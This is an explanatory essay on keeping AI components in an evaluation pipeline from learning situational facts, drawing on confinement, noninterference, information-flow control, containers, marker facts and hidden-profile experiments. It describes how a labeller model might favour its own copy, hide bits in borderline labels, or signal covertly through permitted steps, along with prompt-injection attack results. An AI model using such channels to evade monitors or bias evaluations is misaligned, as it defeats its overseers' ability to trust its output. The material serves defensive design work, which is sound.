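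*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes how to find such cases from a diagram of the connections between agents. The diagram shows what each agent can observe, and therefore which facts the agents have only as distributed knowledge. A hub that reads every agent's output can make any distinction the combined outputs allow. In the laboratory's pipeline, the designer should therefore pay particular attention to the report writer and any component that can read the shared log.

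The test has to use the running pipeline. At several points during a job, the laboratory can copy the labeller's full context, give it to a fresh copy of the model, ask that copy the questions, and then discard it. The original labeller carries on without seeing the questions, so the test does not reveal the fact to it. Testing late in the job is important because clues may have accumulated by then.

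The laboratory can also give a separate model everything the components have received and ask it the same questions. Suppose the control scores 40%, the labeller in the pipeline 42% and the separate model 95%. Then the labeller has learned little or nothing from its connections, but the pipeline as a whole contains enough information to identify the labeller's role. One careless summary could pass that information to the labeller. A low score from the separate model would be less informative, because a more capable model might find a connection that it missed.

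If the labeller has worked out its role, the laboratory can look for the source by removing one clue at a time and repeating the test. The results can mislead when clues interact. Suppose the labeller scores 70% with a log entry and a file name, and 40% with neither. If the clues are useful only in combination, removing either one will reduce the score to 40%, and each will seem responsible for the whole gain. If both reveal the same fact, removing either one will leave the score at 70%, and the laboratory will wrongly conclude that neither clue helps unless it also tests with both removed.

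## Can the leakage be blocked by design?

Testing finds a leak only after a component has received something it should not have. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have tried to build systems in which leaks cannot happen. They mostly wanted to protect military files and commercial data, but two of their ideas, confinement and noninterference, also apply to an AI component that a designer wants to keep uninformed.

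### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but the program has to see the data it works on and might pass it to the program's owner. If the program did its job badly, the customer could tell from the wrong results, but a leak would usually leave no evidence.

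The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file that its owner can read or remembering it until the owner next uses the program. It could also hide information in the bill, which the owner has to receive, though a strict format for bills would limit this to a few bits or tens of bits. Or it could alternate between heavy and light computing while another program measures how fast the machine runs. This signal is noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry a message reliably, however small the effect on speed.

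Lampson called these storage channels, legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. The laboratory's comparison has all three. The component that collects the transcripts knows both models' names, which the labeller should not learn. The shared folder is a storage channel between the two components, and the transcripts are a legitimate channel. If the labeller can see when each transcript arrives, the timing is a covert channel.

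Lampson's simplest solution was to forbid the program from calling any other program, but he considered this quite impractical and proposed weaker rules instead. The program must remember nothing from one use to the next, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined in the same way. The customer must also determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can calculate the bill in advance, and the operating system can hold the program to a fixed pace. In the laboratory, the orchestrator could similarly deliver the transcripts in an order and at times it had fixed beforehand.

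Holding every program to a fixed pace can be inefficient. Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

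### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a precise condition for ruling out leaks. A secret does not interfere with a component if changing the secret changes nothing the component observes. According to SRI, the research institute where it originated, the theory has provided a formal foundation for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

Suppose V(s) is everything the labeller receives when the secret has the value s, with all else unchanged. Noninterference requires that

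V(s) = V(s′) for any two values s and s′

If the pipeline makes random choices, every value of the secret must give the same distribution of V. The labeller's input then carries no information about the secret, whatever the labeller believed beforehand.

The laboratory can satisfy this condition for some facts but not others.

| Fact that changes | Effect on the labeller's input | Can noninterference hold? |
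|---|---|---|
| Whether the laboratory will retire the loser | None, if only the report writer's template mentions it | Yes |
| Whether engineers will check some labels by hand | None, if they choose the labels after the job | Yes |
| Whether this is a comparison or an ordinary marking job | Problems appear twice or once | Only if each transcript goes to a fresh copy, or all jobs look alike |
| Which models wrote the answers | The answers themselves change | No |

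The labeller cannot mark the successor's answers without reading them, and their style is evidence of who wrote them. The laboratory could have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but this might remove the hesitations and vague phrases that make an answer evasive. The same conflict between hiding the secret and doing the task arises whenever a component's result should depend on the secret.

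People can also break noninterference. If engineers write a more careful marking scheme because they know that a model's retirement is at stake, the labeller's input depends on the retirement plan even though nobody mentioned it. Noninterference also covers only what the labeller receives, so it can hold while the labeller remains 90% sure, from its training, that laboratories retire the losing model.

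Strict noninterference would rule out so much useful work that practical defences aim for weaker guarantees. Researchers built most of these defences to prevent data theft or to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, so their test results are only indirect evidence of how well they would keep AI components from learning about their situation.

### Filtering the context

The most direct defence is to remove unneeded information before a component starts work. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for personal assistants. An assistant that books a restaurant table may need its user's phone number but not their medical history. An ordinary assistant has the user's whole profile in its context and has to decide what to reveal in response to each question.

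AirGapAgent divides this job between two models. The first reads the task and the profile and selects the relevant items. The second talks to the restaurant with only those items in its context. The restaurant's messages never reach the first model, so they cannot make it release more. If the restaurant asks for something else, the user can decide whether to provide it.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on private data from 20 invented users, with 26 items each. An attacker asked the assistant for an item it should not reveal and gave a false reason, such as that aliens were invading and the user's age was vital to saving the Earth. One such question reduced the share of private data protected by an assistant based on Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%. With the filter, the assistant protected 97%, and the researchers report only a small loss of usefulness.

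The remaining errors came from the filter, which is itself a model and offers no formal guarantee. Its task was also easy, since a list of named items is simpler to sort than a log or a page of notes. It judged each item separately, so it would miss fragments that reveal something only in combination. In the laboratory, the filter would have to read the withheld fact to remove it, so it could not share a context with the labeller. It also could not remove the style of the transcripts, because the labeller needs the text.

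*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a later system that also checks outputs. It enforces its main rules in ordinary code that the agent cannot influence. A person can register the protected records, or the system can infer them from existing access permissions. A model then compares each proposed output with those records, so it can catch paraphrases that a search for fixed patterns would miss. The model returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

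Even a one-word verdict from the checker can give a component information. Suppose the component proposes the message "The current model is in this comparison" and then "The current model is not in this comparison". If the checker blocks only the true message, the component learns whether the current model is in the comparison. The laboratory should therefore send the checker's verdicts to an engineer or an ordinary program, not back to the component.

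### Fixed output formats

A designer can also restrict the form of a component's output. If the labeller may return only "correct", "wrong" or "evasive", it cannot add a comment such as "these look like my own answers". A program can enforce this by rejecting any other output, or by limiting the model to valid labels as it writes.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this method in the design of FIDES, a Microsoft system for protecting AI agents. Suppose an agent has to find out whether an email asks for a meeting, but the email might contain malicious instructions. FIDES can give the email to an isolated model that has no tools and can return only true or false. FIDES ranks output formats by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text, which has no limit. A designer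 can then allow a true-or-false answer where free text based on the same email is blocked. But they left restricted formats out of the version they evaluated because most of the test tasks did not need them, so their results do not show how much protection such formats provide.

A narrow format limits each answer, but not the total. If each of n answers can take k values, together they can carry up to

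n × log₂ k bits

One true-or-false answer carries at most 1 bit, but 10,000 of them can carry 10,000 bits. That is enough for 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or about 200 words. If each answer can take three values instead of two, the limit rises to about 15,850 bits.

A labeller could hide a message in only some of its labels, because most have to be right. But if 500 transcripts were borderline between two labels, it could choose either label for each and so send up to 500 bits. The withheld fact might take only a few bits if the receiver already had the question and needed only the answer.

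The laboratory can reduce the capacity by having a program add up the labels before any other component sees them. There are about 50 million ways to divide 10,000 transcripts among three labels, so the totals can carry less than 26 bits, much like Lampson's restricted bill. However, the component that computes the statistics could then no longer compare the two models problem by problem, so the program would have to make any such comparison. A strict output format also doesn't protect the labeller, which still has to read thousands of transcripts in free text.

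### Tags that follow the data

Information-flow control covers the whole pipeline, while filters and formats work at one point in it. Software outside the model tags each piece of data, passes the tag on to anything derived from it, and enforces rules on which data may influence which outputs. Researchers call these tags "labels", but they are unrelated to the labeller's marks.

Each piece of data can have a tag that lists the components and people allowed to read it. If the system combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to readers that both tags allow. Suppose the transcripts may go to the labeller and the report writer, while the retirement plan may go to the report writer and the engineers. A text based on both may go only to the report writer.

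In FIDES, this works in three steps:

1. The system tags every message and every tool result.
2. It keeps one tag for the whole context of the planner, the model that decides what to do next. This tag combines the tags of everything the planner has read.
3. When the planner asks to use a tool or send data, ordinary code compares the tags with the rules and blocks any forbidden request.

These steps can block too much. Suppose the orchestrator is a model that reads the retirement plan and then writes a marking scheme for the labeller. The code has to block the scheme even if the scheme has nothing to do with the plan, because nobody can be sure which parts of the context influenced it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the tag on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

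FIDES avoids some of these blocks by storing restricted data outside the planner's context and showing the planner only a name, such as "file_3". The planner can then tell the system to put "file_3" in the report without reading it, or ask the isolated model to summarize it. CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses a related method. According to *SPA* (2026), it attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. *APPA* (2026) adds that CaMeL uses separate models to direct the work and to read untrusted material.

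Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, a basic agent carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times. FIDES did so 21 times with its rules switched off and never with them on. But the basic agent also resisted every attack when it had to obey the same kind of rules, so the rules provided the protection. FIDES's advantage was that it could complete more tasks under those rules.

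| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules reduced the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. A better model recovered some of the loss. On the travel tasks, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length.

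Keeping the retirement plan from the labeller is a confidentiality problem, but these results concern malicious instructions and provide little evidence about confidentiality. In the tests, FIDES hid data from the planner only if the data were untrusted, never because they were confidential.

One of the banking tasks also shows that tags cannot stop a model from drawing conclusions from data it is allowed to see. The agent had to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions but showed their dates and amounts. GPT-4o decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. This broke no rule, because the model had used only permitted data. The labeller could also reach a conclusion about its situation from the data it is allowed to see.

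FIDES does not guarantee noninterference either. Costa and colleagues considered that condition too restrictive, and FIDES enforces a weaker one called explicit secrecy. This prevents the system from copying restricted data into a forbidden output, but the system's choice of steps can still reveal information about that data. Suppose the orchestrator sends the labeller a second batch of transcripts only if the current model is behind after the first. Even if the second batch contains no restricted data, a labeller that knows the procedure can infer from the batch's arrival that the current model is behind.

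Other researchers have tried to make the rules less restrictive or easier to work under. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then has the model answer again using only those, so the new answer can have a more permissive tag. *APPA* keeps the strict rule and adds ways to recover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests tags that record how much information an output carries about its sources, and warns that it is hard to decide which parts of a model's context to tag separately. *Agent libOS* (2026) checks data at the boundaries between programs, but does not claim to establish noninterference or to control what a recipient does with the data after delivery.

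It is hard to tell how much these rules add to the separation of models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared its own system with CaMeL on the Slack part of AgentDojo. Both resisted all 105 attacks even without rules on the flow of data, so the test could not show any benefit from the rules. How FIDES enforces its rules is also disputed. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* objects that FIDES leaves enforcement to a language model, but in Costa and colleagues' own description, ordinary code makes the decision.

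These systems are poorly suited to protecting situational facts for two reasons. First, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes that the planner's model is trustworthy, and attributes the same assumption to CaMeL and FIDES. A designer who worries that copies of a model might favour that model cannot assume this, because an untrustworthy planner could use its choice among permitted steps as a hidden signal. Second, the tags themselves can reveal facts. According to *APPA*, a system called Prudentia builds on FIDES by showing the tags and rules to the model so that it can plan around them. If the labeller saw a file called "retirement plan" with a tag that barred the labeller from reading it, the tag would confirm that somebody wanted to keep the plan from the labeller.

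### Boundaries enforced by the operating system

Running each component in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools, is simpler than tracking every piece of data. The operating system then blocks the component's access to everything outside the container.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses containers to separate three roles, mostly on software tasks. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files or run code. The Executor does both but receives only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then decides whether the work passes. The benchmark measures coordination and the flow of task information, not of situational facts.

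The researchers compared a system that enforced roles with containers to one that assigned the same roles only in prompts. They used 25 tasks and models from three companies, and 400 of the 450 runs were valid. The two systems had statistically indistinguishable pass rates, but Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with containers. An instruction to stay in a role is therefore a weak boundary, and a designer who looks only at the finished work may not notice that components are crossing it. The containers may not account for the whole difference, because the components in the prompt-only system also shared their message history.

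Separation didn't necessarily make the work worse. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs from TeamBench, counting runs as passed if they lacked only the final sign-off. On that count, the full team passed 36.0% of tasks and a single agent with all the information passed 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even if a container stops a component from opening a file, another component can still describe the file's contents to it. In 792 TeamBench runs, the Planner's messages contained on average 79% of the important terms in the requirements. The tasks depended on the Planner passing on this information, but the figure shows how much can cross a boundary through an approved channel. Only 24% of the terms appeared in the Executor's exchanges with its tools. Kim and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on what reached the Executor, which may have understood terms it never used.

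Someone also has to decide what goes into each container. Xiong and colleagues found that models managing other components give them access to far more files than those components use. The rate at which the components ran into forbidden files differed about twelvefold among capable managers. In the laboratory, engineers should therefore set the boundaries themselves. They should also check what the container reveals, since AISI's agent learned about its operators from inside a sandbox.

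### Fresh copies without memory

Lampson's requirement that a confined program remember nothing has a direct equivalent for AI. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed starting every task from the same saved state, so that a system could not carry information from one task to the next. He pointed out that this also makes a system more consistent and easier to debug.

Suppose one transcript in 100 contains a phrase that reveals the withheld fact, and the labeller has 10,000 transcripts to mark. A labeller with memory will come across the phrase after about 100 transcripts on average, and the fact can then bias its labels for the remaining 9,900. If each transcript goes to a fresh copy of the labeller instead, about 100 copies will see the phrase, and each will mark only one transcript, so the share of labels at risk falls from about 99% to 1%.

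This doesn't help against a clue that appears in every transcript or in the marking scheme, because every copy receives it. The copies also have the same weights, so they are likely to interpret the clue the same way.

Memory can also return through storage. Drexler's plan for an engineering system includes a catalogue where one component saves successful designs for others to use. He wanted it to hold only compact technical descriptions. If the laboratory kept a similar collection of difficult transcripts to help its labellers mark consistently, clues could accumulate there instead of in the labellers' contexts. There is little evidence on how systems handle such slow accumulation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across sessions.

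### Marker facts

All these defences depend on the designer knowing the possible routes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that information can pass between agents in ways that look the same as harmless interaction, even to someone who can see every message. A designer can look for unexpected routes by planting a marker fact, an invented detail that exists in only one place.

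The laboratory might give the report the working title "Heron" in the report writer's template, mention a meeting in "the Larch room" in the engineers' notes, and put a third invented name in the orchestrator's instructions. After each run, a program would search the labeller's context for these names. The laboratory could also ask a separate copy of the labeller, with the same context, for the report's working title. If it answered "Heron", something from the template must have reached the labeller, and the laboratory could start looking for the leak there.

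Markers can reveal leaks but not prevent them. They also miss many leaks, because a component that summarizes a document may keep the withheld fact and drop the irrelevant name used as a marker. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' experiment on private data, exact markers and recognizable formats together accounted for only 18% of the leaks. If the laboratory finds no marker in 200 runs, it can be 95% confident that markers reach the labeller in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. But if a marker accompanies the withheld fact only 18% of the time, the fact could be leaking in as many as 8% of runs.

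A marker also cannot detect what a component infers. A labeller that recognizes its own style in the transcripts has learned something without receiving any text from the template. The markers should look ordinary, because an odd name with no purpose could suggest to a component that somebody is watching it.

### Withholding knowledge during training

A designer who controls training can also try to keep general knowledge out of a component's weights. In a 2015 report, Drexler proposed a radical way to do this. A capable AI system would first rewrite a learning system to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn, which he called intelligence distillation. This would tend to remove facts, because they take up space and a teacher can supply them later. People would then teach each copy only the material for its speciality and record what they had taught, which he called knowledge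 metering. They could shrink each trained copy again to remove anything its speciality did not need.

As in his later report, Drexler argued that a system could not infer many of the missing facts, such as the vocabulary of a language it had never encountered. But he admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much informal knowledge of the world a system could infer. He also warned that people could combine safe components into a risky system. The proposal was theoretical and started from an AI technology that could improve itself without limit, so it offers no measurements.

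Drexler's method would suit some of the laboratory's components better than others. A component that computes a margin of error needs to know very little besides mathematics. But the labeller has to recognize evasive answers on many subjects, and the ordinary text it would learn this from contains a lot about AI.

A less drastic method is to filter selected material out of the training text and then train a general model as usual. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, removing text relevant to biological threats. The models had much less of this knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (small pieces of text). But the models could use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the context.

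If situational knowledge behaves like this biological knowledge, a filter would make other leaks less informative without stopping them. For example, if a stray message revealed that the current model is in the comparison, the labeller could infer less about that model's future if it had not already learned in training that laboratories retire the loser. But if the labeller then read in a log entry that the laboratory will retire the loser, the filter would no longer limit that inference.

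The filter would also have to cover later training, because models learn about themselves there too, as Berglund and colleagues noted. The laboratory cannot filter the training of a model that already exists, so it would need to train a separate one to do the marking. That model would not be a copy of either model in the comparison. It might still recognize what the labels were for, but they would not affect its own future.

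## What does it cost to keep components uninformed?

A defence that keeps components uninformed can block useful work, as FIDES's rules did. Even a defence that blocked only what its designer intended would hurt performance if the components needed one another's information. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in groups of people since the 1980s, and AI researchers have repeated their experiments with language models. These experiments almost always withheld information about the task, such as road conditions or medical records, rather than facts about the models' own situation.

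### Hidden profiles

According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 to study how groups pool information. All members of a group receive some facts in common, which favour a wrong choice. Each member also has a clue that nobody else has, and the right choice becomes clear only when the group combines the clues. The members don't know that their information differs.

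*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and walking trails blocked by a mudslide. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Each clue means little alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so people should drive to North Hill.

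The researchers gave three tasks of this kind to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and ran it on 15 models from four families. Groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% in groups and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well a group of its copies did.

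The size of this gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. They wrote three more and adapted five from studies of people. HiddenBench therefore measures how much accuracy agents lose when the facts are split among them and the task requires combining those facts. An ordinary pipeline may contain few such tasks.

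### Failing to send and failing to use

A group can fail because the member with a clue never mentions it, or because the others receive the clue and still reach the wrong answer. The designer could address the first failure by requiring fuller reports, without giving any component a wider view in advance, but fuller reports won't help components that fail to use the facts they receive.

To find out which problem HiddenBench had exposed, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could evidently use the clues once they had them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% on the full benchmark without required disclosure, well above its 17.3% on these tasks. Either the 18 tasks were unusually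 hard or the researchers ran them differently.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They divided the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among teams of 2 to 100 agents and compared the teams with a single agent that had all the data. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder problems. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, succeeded 36.9% of the time across all team sizes.

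Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gathered enough information but failed to combine it. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for answers that were at least nearly right and 62% for exact ones. But an agent that never received another agent's count could also come close to the right total, so near misses don't show whether the agent lacked information or failed to combine it. The benchmark is also stricter than most pipelines, because it requires every agent to submit the complete answer.

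Agents in HiddenBench had no reason to suspect that they were missing information, but the reasoning was easy once they had shared all the clues. Agents in Silo-Bench received hints about the structure of the problem, which gave them a reason to exchange data, but they then had to carry out an exact calculation across many messages.

Dividing information among agents reduces accuracy less when the facts they all have don't point to a wrong answer. One experiment in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided accurate patient records among GPT-4o agents by type of clinical information. When the facts that all the agents had were enough to answer the question, accuracy fell from 94.3% with undivided records to 87.8%. When the answer also required a fact that only one agent had, it fell from 91.0% to 79.7%. A failure to send facts probably doesn't explain the first drop,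 since every agent already had enough to answer.

The agents' record of the case deteriorated more than their answers did. Wan and colleagues scored how many of the original facts survived in the information the group had put together, and this score fell from 0.88 to 0.58 in both sets of questions. A pipeline can therefore give the right answer and still leave a poor record for whoever uses it next. In a harsher test, the researchers also planted false evidence. They took 100 cases where the agents had answered correctly but left false statements in the record, and asked for a full clinical plan based on that record. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct facts.

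Chu and Shen distinguish a third kind of failure, in which a message's format has no room for information the receiver needs. They added other specifications to their example of the ordered and delivered connectors and tested it on 60 cases. When the agents reported only their own estimates of whether the product met the order, the combined prediction was right in 44 cases. When they forwarded the specifications, it was right in all 60. The two Qwen models had calculated their own estimates perfectly, so the format alone caused the errors. Narrow output formats make leaks easier to control, but they can cause this kind of failure.

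In another of their tests, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries, with messages limited to 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without seeing the code, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When it received the code first, the answer was right every time, because it could send the entry the other agent needed. A strictly scoped pipeline might prevent that exchange. However, when the researchers encoded the manual more compactly, all of it fitted into one message and sending the error code first gave no advantage.

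Giving a model the whole manual was not always enough either. When the manual had 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received all of them but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

### What builders recommend

Companies that build AI agents have met the same problems in commercial products. The best-known argument for sharing context is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published in June 2025 by Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. It gives the hypothetical example of splitting the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two agents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original, and a third agent has to combine the two.

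Giving both agents the original request would not solve this, because each also makes choices the request doesn't mention, such as visual style. If neither can see the other's choices, the results will clash. Yan therefore recommends sharing everything an agent has done, including its intermediate steps, and rejecting by default any design that doesn't do this. This advice is nearly the opposite of scoping, and the simplest design that follows it is a single agent that works one step at a time.

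One day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a product that did use several agents. A lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search at the same time and return their findings. On the company's own research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The single agent failed with slow, sequential searches, while the team could divide the search among its subagents.

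The subagents needed more than a title for their task, though they did not need to know everything. When the lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It considered the design a poor fit for work, such as most programming, in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

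So the two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest, and both have since revised their advice. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still warns against having several agents write parts of a program in parallel, but reports good results when one agent writes and others advise or review. The review agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, about 58% of which are severe. Yan says this works best when the reviewer starts without the coder's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and may question an unsafe instruction that the coder followed.

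The coder needs the wider context afterwards to reject findings that conflict with the user's wishes or go beyond the task. Yan also reports that when a less capable agent asks a stronger one for advice, Cognition found it better to pass on the full context. These are a company's observations of its own product. The bug counts don't compare reviewers with and without context, so it is hard to tell from them how much the isolation helped.

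Anthropic has become more cautious about using several agents. In January 2026, its *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reported that some teams had spent months on elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In October 2026, Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents, and revealing context and tools to the main agent as it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. Anthropic charges customers for the text its models process, so its advice to process less is more credible than advice to process more would be.

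### Several agents against one

Anthropic's team of agents did far more computing than a single agent, so its 90.2% improvement does not show that dividing information is harmless. Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as the single agent. In a related test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

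A fair comparison gives single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* did this with Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models, on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents consistently matched or beat the teams.

*PACE* (2026) summarizes several other comparisons with similar results. In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim and others tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that using several agents helped less as the underlying model became more competent. Once the model's competence on the task passed about 45%, adding agents made the results worse. Ferreira and others ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote over several answers from the same model.

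In a typical debate, every agent sees the whole problem, so comparing debates with single agents measures what extra agents add but not what is lost when each agent sees only a part. TeamBench is more relevant because its components had different information. Its full team did no worse than a single agent that had all the information, but the planner could pass on most of what it knew.

### When isolation helps

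Withholding information from a component can also make it better at its job. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent that must look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. A separate lookup agent can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

Unneeded text also costs money, because the model processes it at every later step. If the support agent took 30 more steps, 2,000 tokens of order history would add 60,000 tokens of reading. A 100-token summary would add 3,000, plus the 2,000 the lookup agent reads once. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* makes the same point about long programming sessions, where the user may need to know how an existing service checks passwords but does not need every file the agent opened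 to find out.

These savings are largest when a job requires a lot of reading and produces a short answer. But Anthropic found that systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarize results for one another.

The experiments and the builders' advice suggest that a job can be divided without much trouble if somebody can say in advance what a good result looks like, the component's choices don't have to match choices made elsewhere, and the receiver knows what to ask for. Looking up an order and checking a calculation meet these conditions. Reviewing code mostly does, as long as somebody with more context filters the results. The Flappy Bird example doesn't meet them because the choices have to match, and a hidden profile doesn't because nobody knows what to ask for.

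The job also has to be separable from the work around it. Many teams divide a project by type of work, with one agent writing a feature and another writing its tests. Anthropic warns that this often backfires. The two agents need nearly the same information, and each handoff loses some of it. Anthropic recommends dividing a project according to which pieces of work need the same context.

In the laboratory's comparison, the statistics job and the transcript collection both divide cleanly. Labelling does too if the marking scheme is good, because each transcript can be labelled separately. The report divides least well because it depends on all the earlier work.

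### Does performance depend on situational facts?

The components in these experiments lacked information about floods, lists of numbers, illnesses and connectors. Cognition and Anthropic likewise want components to share requirements, code and earlier decisions. Evidence that components need such facts about their tasks doesn't show that they need to know who oversees them, which model they are or whether the job is a test.

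HiddenBench includes one exception, a test in which Li and colleagues told agents something about their circumstances, namely that other agents had different information. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. Telling the agents to share all their information raised it further, to 46.7%.

A fixed procedure improved accuracy more, without revealing the fact. In two rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18-task sample, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The gains might be smaller elsewhere, because the starting rates were again low. Still, the high final rates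 suggest that a designer can sometimes replace a situational fact with an instruction that has the same effect.

This is harder when the withheld fact is the purpose of the work. Suppose a transcript contains a correct answer to a different question from the one in the problem. If the labels are for comparing two models, the labeller should mark the answer wrong, as it would for any model. If the labels are for finding faulty problems, the answer may be the most useful one in the batch, because it suggests that the problem is ambiguous. A labeller that knew the purpose could work out what to do, but one that doesn't know it needs a rule, which the engineers can write only if they have thought of the case in advance.

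Withholding the purpose therefore does more harm when the work contains more unusual cases and when the engineers are less able to foresee them. The engineers could reduce the harm by letting the labeller return "unclear" and having a person decide those cases. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts were unclear, a person would have 200 decisions to make, which is manageable for an important comparison made a few times a year but not for a company that marks millions of transcripts a day.

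Other situational facts seem less useful. Knowing that it was a copy of one of the models, or that engineers would check 50 of its labels, would probably not help the labeller mark answers more accurately. Knowing about the checks might make it more careful, but the laboratory could instead ask it to be careful with every label. To find out whether such facts help, researchers would have to give components the same task facts, vary only the situational facts and measure the quality of the work. Of the experiments described here, only the test of whether agents knew that their information differed did this.

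### A component that cannot object

Keeping components uninformed can also make them less safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse only if it can tell that a request is harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign while hiding the real purpose of the work from it.

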